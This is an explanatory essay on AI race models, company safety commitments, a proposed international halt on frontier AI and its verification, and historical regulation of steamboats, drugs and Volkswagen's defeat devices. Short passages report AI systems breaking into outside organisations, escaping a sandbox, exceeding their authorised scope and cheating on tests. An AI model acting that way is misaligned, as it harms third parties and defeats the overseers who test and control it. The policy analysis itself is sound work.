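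Technical research can also change the outcome by reducing how much precautions slow a team down. Suppose researchers halve the ground a team loses for each unit of safety. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other, the risk drops from 67% to 42%, the same drop as if diplomats had halved the enmity. Some risk remains because the teams may still turn out to be almost level.

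These results depend on some strong assumptions. One is that the first team to finish wins everything and only its precautions matter, whereas real AI companies share a market and release new models every few months. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can make its AI completely safe by going more slowly, which no company can do today, however slowly it works. Disaster can still be likely in their model, even though the technical problem already has a solution, because nothing makes the teams use it.

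### When safer technology leads to more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents another model, in which making precautions easier to take can backfire. Two states develop a dangerous technology over many rounds. In each round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster harms both states, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

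In one worked example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, one state is ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster. What the states do depends on the risk from the most powerful version each can build:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. If they draw level, both deploy the most powerful one.
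- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

A research result that cut this risk from 21% to 16% would make each deployment safer, but the states would deploy so much more readily that the total danger would rise, an effect called risk compensation. Once the risk is below 17%, further improvements reduce the total danger, because the states have already given up all caution. Bitter enemies reach that point at a higher level of risk, since they are willing to deploy riskier technology. Safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are already reckless.

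The numbers come from a preliminary draft and are illustrations of the mechanism, not measurements of any real technology. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states know the risks and that they settle on the least dangerous outcome when several stable ones are possible. The main version also assumes that a state that learns enough can deploy with no risk, but the findings are similar without that assumption.

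Frontier companies already train and sell very capable models, so most safety improvements probably make those models less dangerous. Risk compensation is more of a worry when a company is holding a model back, because a partial fix might be just good enough to justify releasing it.

Gan compares safety research with a limit on speed. In the scenario, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power they put into capability research, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. If every lab instead had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, but could otherwise race as before, the risk would fall only to 53.6%.

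That last figure depends heavily on diminishing returns. In Gan's equations, five times as much computing power for safety makes researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, though a single good idea could break that pattern. The 75% and the 18 months are judgements that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also adjusts how much finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning until the labs choose to race at the assumed speed, so the calculation can't show that real labs would race that fast. It is more useful for explaining why one lab achieves little by slowing down, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

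*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such races. It paired more than 300 participants in a game where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no difference between 60% and 90%. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either.

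Players tended to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that being ahead made players more careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. They looked for both patterns after their original predictions failed, so the findings need a new test. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company may put other people in danger.

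### What companies did in 2026

If these models are roughly right, a company should find it hard to keep a promise to slow down alone. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. The policy originally required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment.

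Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes an argument similar to the one behind a race model. It says that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

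Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A single company also could not provide some of the protections that later thresholds might require. Better evaluations would have helped Anthropic tell when its old promise applied, but might not have helped it keep that promise.

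Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals. It says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, so it gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Its remaining promises apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

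Later in the year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to part of the training of its newest models. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After the sandbox escape of 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

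In each case, the company was reacting to a fault it had seen in its own systems. Stafford and colleagues' model allows for this, since rivals in it also wait when the most powerful version is clearly too dangerous. Self-interest also explains much of the companies' response, because an agent that ignores its limits is a poor product and another attack on an outside company would have been expensive. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example from 2026 of commercial incentives working as advocates of research expect.

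But the pauses don't clearly show what companies would do without regulation, because OpenAI was also facing a subpoena and draft legislation, which gave it legal as well as commercial reasons to be careful. The pauses also don't show how a company would respond to a fault that its tests had missed, or to a warning that would take years to resolve while a competitor moved ahead.

Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In late September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that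 it contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, so each lab would gain as much from racing as before.

### Does alignment research speed up AI?

Another of Casper's objections to putting research first is that progress on alignment may also bring dangerous systems sooner. The history of chatbots partly supports him. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, partly with safety in mind. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, a far more useful product, and competitors hurried to follow.

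In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Scores on many of the benchmarks rose closely with ability, so a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. This correlation would also appear if larger models simply answered more of the test questions correctly, so the study did not show that safety research causes capabilities to advance.

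Evidence from 2026 suggests that alignment and capability don't always improve together. GPT-5.6 Sol was highly capable but cheated more than earlier public models in METR's tests. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found training methods that reduced alignment failures but made models worse at following instructions. When alignment training makes a product less useful, it gives a company little reason to speed up.

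The harm from releasing models sooner depends on how companies decide when to release them. If they release a model as soon as its reliability reaches a fixed standard, better alignment methods lead to an earlier release but not a safer product. If they weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, better methods will also make the released product more reliable. Both are plausible, and the first probably applies to faults that customers can easily measure.

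Companies would pay for much of the research on making models dependable anyway, because they need dependable products to sell. Outside funding for it adds little safety and may lead to earlier releases. The same money should do more good in research with less commercial value, such as tests for hidden aims or methods that keep a model's reasoning readable but make the model slower.

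## Could regulation keep people safe if alignment were never solved?

Researchers may need decades to learn how to align very capable AI, or may never manage it. Governments that took this possibility seriously could try to make sure that nobody builds such AI at all. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, an essay from August 2023, makes the case for relying on that approach. It deals only with the danger that an AI takes over, and its argument has six steps:

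1. Building an aligned AI does not stop somebody else from building an unaligned one later.
2. Three things might protect people from the unaligned one. An aligned AI could make it impossible for anyone to build a rival, aligned AIs could defend people against it, or governments could keep people from building it.
3. AI companies do not plan to have an AI block all its rivals, and defence would probably fail.
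4. Governments must therefore limit access to advanced AI even if researchers solve alignment.
5. If governments can keep almost everyone from building advanced AI, they can also keep the leading companies from building it.
6. If nobody can build it, and the limit lasts, people are safe from a takeover without alignment.

The author concludes that people who want to prevent extinction should put regulation before alignment. The idea of an AI that blocks its rivals comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and calls this a pivotal act. His toy example is an AI that melts every graphics chip in the world. The author thinks governments are more likely to agree on limits than researchers are to align a superintelligence in time and use it to block rivals. But the author admits that all three kinds of protection look difficult and that there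 may be others.

### Could aligned AI defend people?

One commenter disputed the claim that defence would fail. They argued that an aligned AI with a head start could run factories, do research and claim unused resources in space, so that any later AI would be hopelessly outmatched even with equal technology. The resulting wealth would pay for physical barriers against engineered diseases and for finding software flaws before attackers did. On this view, governments would need a ban only if alignment had failed.

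The author replied that an AI aligned with humans would have to respect their wishes, and that most people would be too frightened to let it build an industrial base in space. It was also unclear whether an AI strong enough to take over the world could build such a base. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI, argue that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, they add, attackers may get the new tools first.

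Nobody knows whether attack or defence will have the advantage. But in the reader's scenario, researchers have already solved alignment well enough to trust an AI with industry and security forces. The scenario is a reason to think that solving alignment could make a ban unnecessary, but people would not have that protection if nobody solved it.

### From almost everyone to everyone

The author says the rules for excluding everyone would be "almost exactly the same" as those for excluding everyone but a few trusted labs. This is largely right about enforcement, since either policy would require governments to track chips and inspect data centres. A complete ban might even be easier to check, because no exempt company could hide forbidden work among permitted work.

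If a few labs keep their access, their governments have a strong reason to enforce the rules against everyone else. A complete ban, however, takes an advantage away from the states whose cooperation it needs. Those states would also have to catch violators without building better AI to help them.

The reader who defended aligned AI thought the biggest obstacle to a ban was doubt about how dangerous misalignment is. So, in this reader's view, research that measured the danger, and demonstrated it if it was real, might do more than anything else to change government policy. The author answered that most people readily believe AI could be misaligned but doubt that it will soon be powerful enough to take over. The reader expected visible progress to increase both the fear of disaster and the desire to get the technology first.

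The reaction to the Hugging Face attack fits that expectation fairly well. Legislators drafted bills and companies paused some of their work, but the White House accord left the companies free to keep racing. The attack vividly demonstrated misaligned behaviour, but it was clearly not an attempt to take over the world. If doubt is the main obstacle, supporters of a ban still need technical researchers to supply the evidence.

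Another reader asked whether a state strong enough to enforce a ban forever would remain a democracy. The author was less worried and expected the restrictions to affect only some industries and researchers.

### Why MIRI moved from research to policy

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, came to favour a ban after two decades of trying other approaches. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By the end of 2020, its leaders considered their latest research programme largely a failure. MIRI (2024) then announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research.

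MIRI gave two main reasons for changing its strategy. It had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and some of its staff had been surprised by how capable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were. The public and policymakers had also been more receptive to warnings about extinction than it had expected. MIRI still called its policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. Its change of strategy is therefore weak evidence that a ban is achievable.

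In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI should do more technical work to support regulation, such as developing safety standards, and did not expect substantial regulatory success within one to three years. One commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too easily. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and said that scientific breakthroughs often come suddenly after years of confusion.

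MIRI also wants a halt that lasts until people understand the technology far better, rather than a permanent ban. It would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could work on alignment. MIRI therefore sees regulation as a way to gain time to solve the problem, whereas the 2023 essay argues that people would be safe even if nobody ever solved it.

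### The Off Switch and the Halt

Governments weren't ready to stop AI development, so MIRI proposed that they at least build the means to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's governance team, develops this proposal. In the paper, an "Off Switch" means the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. A "Halt" means a worldwide stop to the development and deployment of frontier AI, possibly for decades.

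They divide a Halt into stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer, and then stop dangerous work for months or years while they prepared lasting controls. The United States might begin this pause alone if its companies were far enough ahead, but otherwise China would have to join at the start. A long-term moratorium would follow, and governments would lift it only once they had justified confidence that more advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe.

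People who see no need for a Halt might still support an Off Switch, because the same tools would help governments respond to terrorists or stolen models. But governments could not safely wait for proof of danger before using the Off Switch. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control the computers that can run it as well as those that could train another. So governments would have to act on early warning signs, which Barnett and Scher acknowledge people interpret very differently.

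The draft treaty illustrates what a Halt would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) and monitor those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although people could keep using the existing one. The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of AI chips in a monitored facility if it exceeded the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

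*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that three other plans would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. Experts also disagree about whether limits should cover post-training and the computing a model uses to produce its answers, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

One country could not achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a strict national law, such as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would therefore need similar laws in other countries.

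### How inspectors would check a ban

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that known data centres obey the rules.

Tracking new chips looks feasible because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the special memory used with them, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could stop production at any factory whose chips inspectors could not track. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and legal or commercial resistance might defeat the scheme before technical problems do.

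Finding existing chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has found the buildings that house just 15% of the chips, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Satellites can generally spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study, in which a program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find sites below that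 size, but a government that tried could probably hide a larger one.

Inspectors would also have to establish what the chips were doing, preferably without learning trade secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check:

- Security features inside the chips could log what they do.
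- Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips.
- Sensors could measure power use, and inspectors could rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether they got the same result. The power readings would show whether the declared work accounted for all the computing.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could gather evidence independently.

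Governments could begin using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence now, but these methods work poorly against a small and loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress. Until then, governments could switch off any chips they could not monitor, a method Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliable, but this would also end the legitimate work on those chips. Better verification technology would let more of that work continue, which should make it easier for governments to accept a ban.

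Some simple steps would also help inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that companies build AI data centres away from other computing and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying whistleblowers as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and offering asylum to their families. Inspectors could also have the right to enter any site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention grants such a right, but no state has used it.

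### How a fixed limit decays

Inspectors' job would get harder each year as developers learned to train models more efficiently. If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a model that once took *T* FLOP to train takes *T* ÷ *gⁿ* after *n* years. Suppose governments ban training above 10²⁶ FLOP because they believe a dangerous model needs that much. After three years, a developer could train the same model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if *g* is 3, or 4.6 × 10²³ if *g* is 6, both far below the legal limit.

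The same calculation shows how quickly a project could become hard to detect. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 10,000 of them would take between seven and eight months to reach 10²⁶ operations. Three years later, about 370 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time if *g* is 3, or about 46 if *g* is 6. The developer could then use a few containers, or only one, instead of a data centre visible to satellites.

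| Yearly efficiency gain, *g* | FLOP needed after 3 years | FLOP needed after 10 years | Years until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 11.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 2.6 |

These figures leave out improvements in chips, which would shrink a hidden project further. The ten-year figures are not forecasts. A given ability presumably requires some minimum amount of computing, but nobody knows what it is.

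The value of *g* is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use 3, an estimate from a 2024 study of past progress, but progress has not been steady. According to the study, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' normal progress at once. Some important improvements also help by different amounts in small and large training runs, so no single value of *g* fits both. The rate could rise if AI systems do research, or fall if research is banned.

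Governments therefore can't make a ban permanent by setting a single limit and enforcing it well. They could keep lowering the limit, but if progress continued they would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be morally undesirable even if it were. They would instead restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes the ban harder to verify, while allowing work on specialised systems.

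### Could governments stop the research?

Scher lists 28 methods that might help enforce such restrictions, such as using AI to review companies' code and stationing full-time auditors inside them. Monitoring chips would be of limited use, because about half of the technical innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a secret project would probably need more chips at some point to test its findings.

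It may be easier to watch the researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and many would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, three years of progress at the old pace would take 30 to 300 years. But research usually has diminishing returns, so cutting effort by 90% should slow progress by less than 90%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the speed of progress scales with the square root of the computing power devoted to research. If the same were true of research effort as a whole, those three years of progress would take roughly 10 to 30 years.

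By either calculation, a research ban could make the limit last much longer. But both calculations start from a guess and assume that AI development still depends on human researchers. AI systems are easy to copy and hard to find, and they may soon do most of the research. Someone might also discover a way to build AI that needs far less computing power. A ban is therefore more likely to last if it begins before AI can do research without people.

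### Koonin's three constraints

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary in the US Department of Energy, doubts that governments could limit AI development worldwide. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he accepts that countries can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but argues that verification, national self-interest and the benefits of AI would be obstacles to global limits on development.

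He contrasts verifying AI development with verifying nuclear weapons, which require large plants and special materials that inspectors can look for. He says AI development leaves no comparable physical traces, can be done in a bedroom, and, on rented cloud computers, looks the same as running a weather forecast. This overstates the problem for today's frontier training, which depends on chips from a handful of factories and on data centres that satellites can see. Governments could also require the owners of rented clusters to check what their customers are doing.

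Koonin's case is stronger for small research projects and copied models. Baker and colleagues agree that nobody can yet reliably verify what a known data centre is doing if its operator is determined to cheat. As efficiency improves, frontier training will increasingly resemble the activity Koonin describes. His objection is therefore weak against a ban that starts soon and lasts a few years, but strong against a permanent ban that lets research continue.

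Koonin predicts that states will abandon an AI agreement when keeping it goes against their interests, as many did with promises to cut greenhouse gas emissions. He expects the temptation to be greater with AI because it also offers military advantages. He argues that democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could cheat.

Gan examines when two self-interested rivals would keep to a pause. In one example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less to copy as the gap closed. The leader would have those 12 months to discover any cheating and respond.

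But countries keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months in the example. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement could catch up in 5.7 months. As the warning time shrinks, both countries must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. The agreement stops being worthwhile once monitoring costs either country more than it gains from the agreement, which happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries would have no reason to enter the agreement.

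These figures depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, and the model also allows for both countries to keep racing. But they do show that Koonin's constraint need not rule out every agreement, since selfish rivals may comply while each still has time to respond to cheating. Even with monitoring at half the cost, the agreement in Gan's example lasts less than three years, while Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for a five-year pause. A treaty that limited chip production should give countries more time, but secret improvements in training efficiency would reduce it.

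The comparison with emissions also overlooks a country's own interest in stopping. A country that cuts emissions bears the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone. If superintelligence might kill the people who build it, a country that stops also protects itself from its own project. But the danger will affect leaders' decisions only if they believe in it, and Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

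Koonin's remaining objection is that voters would not accept restraint for long, because doctors, farmers, teachers and patients all stand to gain from better AI. Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by letting people keep existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. People would still miss out on whatever more capable general models could do, and the loss would grow each year the ban lasted. Support might also weaken if the ban prevented disasters, because voters would not see the most persuasive evidence that it was necessary.

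Koonin wants the United States to require its AI companies to document their models' capabilities and tests for a government body. He also wants the country to strengthen its defences against AI attacks and stay ahead of its rivals. He would limit international agreements to narrow uses, such as AI that designs biological weapons. He supports public funding for interpretability research, because understanding what models have learned could make them easier to regulate. Governments could adopt most of these measures more easily than a worldwide ban. But none of them would stop a company from building superintelligence, so people would still be in danger if nobody had learned to align it.

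## Have other technologies been regulated into safety before they were understood?

Governments have often regulated a technology before anyone understood it, although Koonin hopes that understanding AI models will make them easier to regulate. The United States made steamboats safer while engineers were still arguing about why boilers exploded, and its drug regulator approves medicines even when nobody can fully explain how they work. Investigators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars exceeded emissions limits before they knew how the cars passed the official test. Governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals before scientists had confirmed what was causing the ozone hole above Antarctica.

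### Steamboat boilers

A boiler on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis in February 1830 and killed perhaps 60 people. Engineers disagreed about what caused such explosions. Some believed water in a boiler could break down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Many rivermen thought only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler.

The US Treasury gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to investigate. Its researchers watched water boil in a small glass boiler, measured the strength of metals and blew up boilers in a quarry. They showed that the hydrogen theory was wrong and that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a quick one. In 1836 they recommended inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An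 Explosion*.

Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838) only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati that April and killed about 150 people. Under the act, inspectors examined boilers every six months and judged whether they were "sound and fit for use", but the law prescribed no test and no pressure limit. The boat's owner paid the inspector $5 a visit. In 1843 Congress was still asking examiners how to test boilers and what limit to set.

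The U.S. Congress answered both questions in a second law, which took effect on the western rivers in January 1853. It required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled a boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working level. A new boiler 42 inches across, with plates a quarter of an inch thick, could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, so inspectors tested it at 165. They rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard. The law also required gauges, safety valves and a reliable water supply, and inspectors began to license engineers and pilots.

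John G. Burke's 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" describes this as a free market failing and giving way to enlightened regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) challenged that account in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* with new estimates of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The table shows averages of their yearly rates. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile.

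| Years | Law in force | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | None for most of the period | 2.0 | 21 | 92 |
| 1839–1852 | 1838 law | 0.93 | 8.8 | 111 |
| 1853–1860 | 1852 law | 0.23 | 2.8 | 72 |

Steamboat travel was already becoming safer before either law, although annual deaths rose between the two laws because traffic grew so fast. Langlois and colleagues estimated the long-run trend, adjusting for the boats' age and crowding, and looked for a shift after each law. They found none after the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, their results imply about 65% fewer explosions per person-mile than the trend alone would have produced. In a separate projection, the reduction shrank from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860, so the law may mainly have brought forward improvements that were already coming.

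These figures have several weaknesses. Langlois and colleagues did not publish the calculation behind their finding on the 1838 law. Just before 1852, many owners had also fitted a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The pump may explain some of the improvement. The death counts are also uncertain. The estimates imply 111 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in 1860, but Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* counted 80 in its main tally.

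Under the 1838 law, an owner who did not hand in an inspection certificate lost the boat's licence, and a boat that ran without one risked a $500 penalty and seizure. But the law did not say what should happen if the certificate was unfavourable. Invention & Technology is therefore only partly right to blame the law's failure on weak enforcement and to say that officials had almost no means of stopping a boat that failed inspection. Inspectors also depended on the owners for their fees, and Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, calls them "notoriously ineffectual".

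Stricter enforcement alone would probably have achieved little. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a hydrostatic test, so even a diligent inspector had no good standard to enforce. The 1852 law changed the test, the inspectors' pay and their powers together, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The Treasury also promoted a more scientific device, the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted when a boiler overheated. It grew out of the Franklin Institute's research, and hundreds of boats carried it by 1855. Engineers hated it, and Bernhardt reports that it apparently worked badly. It was out of use by the early 1860s, while the cruder pressure test remained in use.

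The 1852 law did not cover boilers on land, and according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* it exempted ferries, tugs and steamers under 150 tons. Insurers and engineers did much of the work to make other boilers safer. Design World reports that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, set standards through its own inspectors, and that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a testing code in 1884. Hartford still counted 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote detailed rules for boilers, and the engineers' society published a full construction code a decade later. States then made the code law.

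### Drugs after thalidomide

In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded by requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. They did not have to show that it worked, and they could begin selling after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

Thalidomide nearly got through this system. A German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe malformations in an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept returning the application as incomplete. She didn't know how the drug affected embryos, but she had seen reports of nerve damage in adults and thought the applicant's evidence was poor. The drug did not go on sale there, but the applicant had already given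 tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for trial use, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove through well-controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it stopped allowing new drugs to be sold merely because the FDA had not objected. In these trials, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment. Apart from the treatment, the two groups should differ only by chance, so a large difference in their health is evidence about the drug. Researchers can get this evidence without knowing how the drug works in the body. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy, but scientists did not identify the protein through which it harms embryos until 2010.

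The effect of the 1962 law on patients' health is harder to measure, because nobody can count the people whom rejected drugs would have hurt or delayed drugs would have saved. The FDA applied the new standard to older drugs and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them noticeably better. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962.

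Trials also miss rare harms, as AI evaluations do. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one case. A drug that causes more cases of a common illness can also go unnoticed, because doctors expect to see some cases anyway. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

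Drug approval is the best precedent for regulating something nobody understands, because the seller has to supply the evidence that a drug is safe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, could keep thalidomide off the US market without proving that it was dangerous. Companies test a drug on a few dozen people before they try it on thousands, and they must keep reporting harm after approval. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a release until the developer produced good evidence of safety, and then allow wider use in stages.

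The comparison with drugs has limits even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The FDA accepts measured risks to some patients in exchange for benefits to others, which makes little sense for a model that might endanger everyone. Drug trials also put mainly volunteers at risk, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during testing.

### Volkswagen's defeat devices

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car's exhaust stayed within legal limits during a set driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. The law banned defeat devices, which reduce a car's pollution controls in ordinary driving. Regulators knew that manufacturers might use them. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled claims that they had done so, but regulators still relied mainly on laboratory tests for cars.

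The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. It expected to show that American diesels were clean and that Europe could copy them. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

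The engineers could not say why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and issued a software update, but California's regulator tested the cars again and found the problem remained. The company confessed in September 2015, after officials threatened to withhold approval for its next models. Its software monitored the steering wheel, speed and other signals, and ran the full pollution controls only when the pattern matched the official test. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

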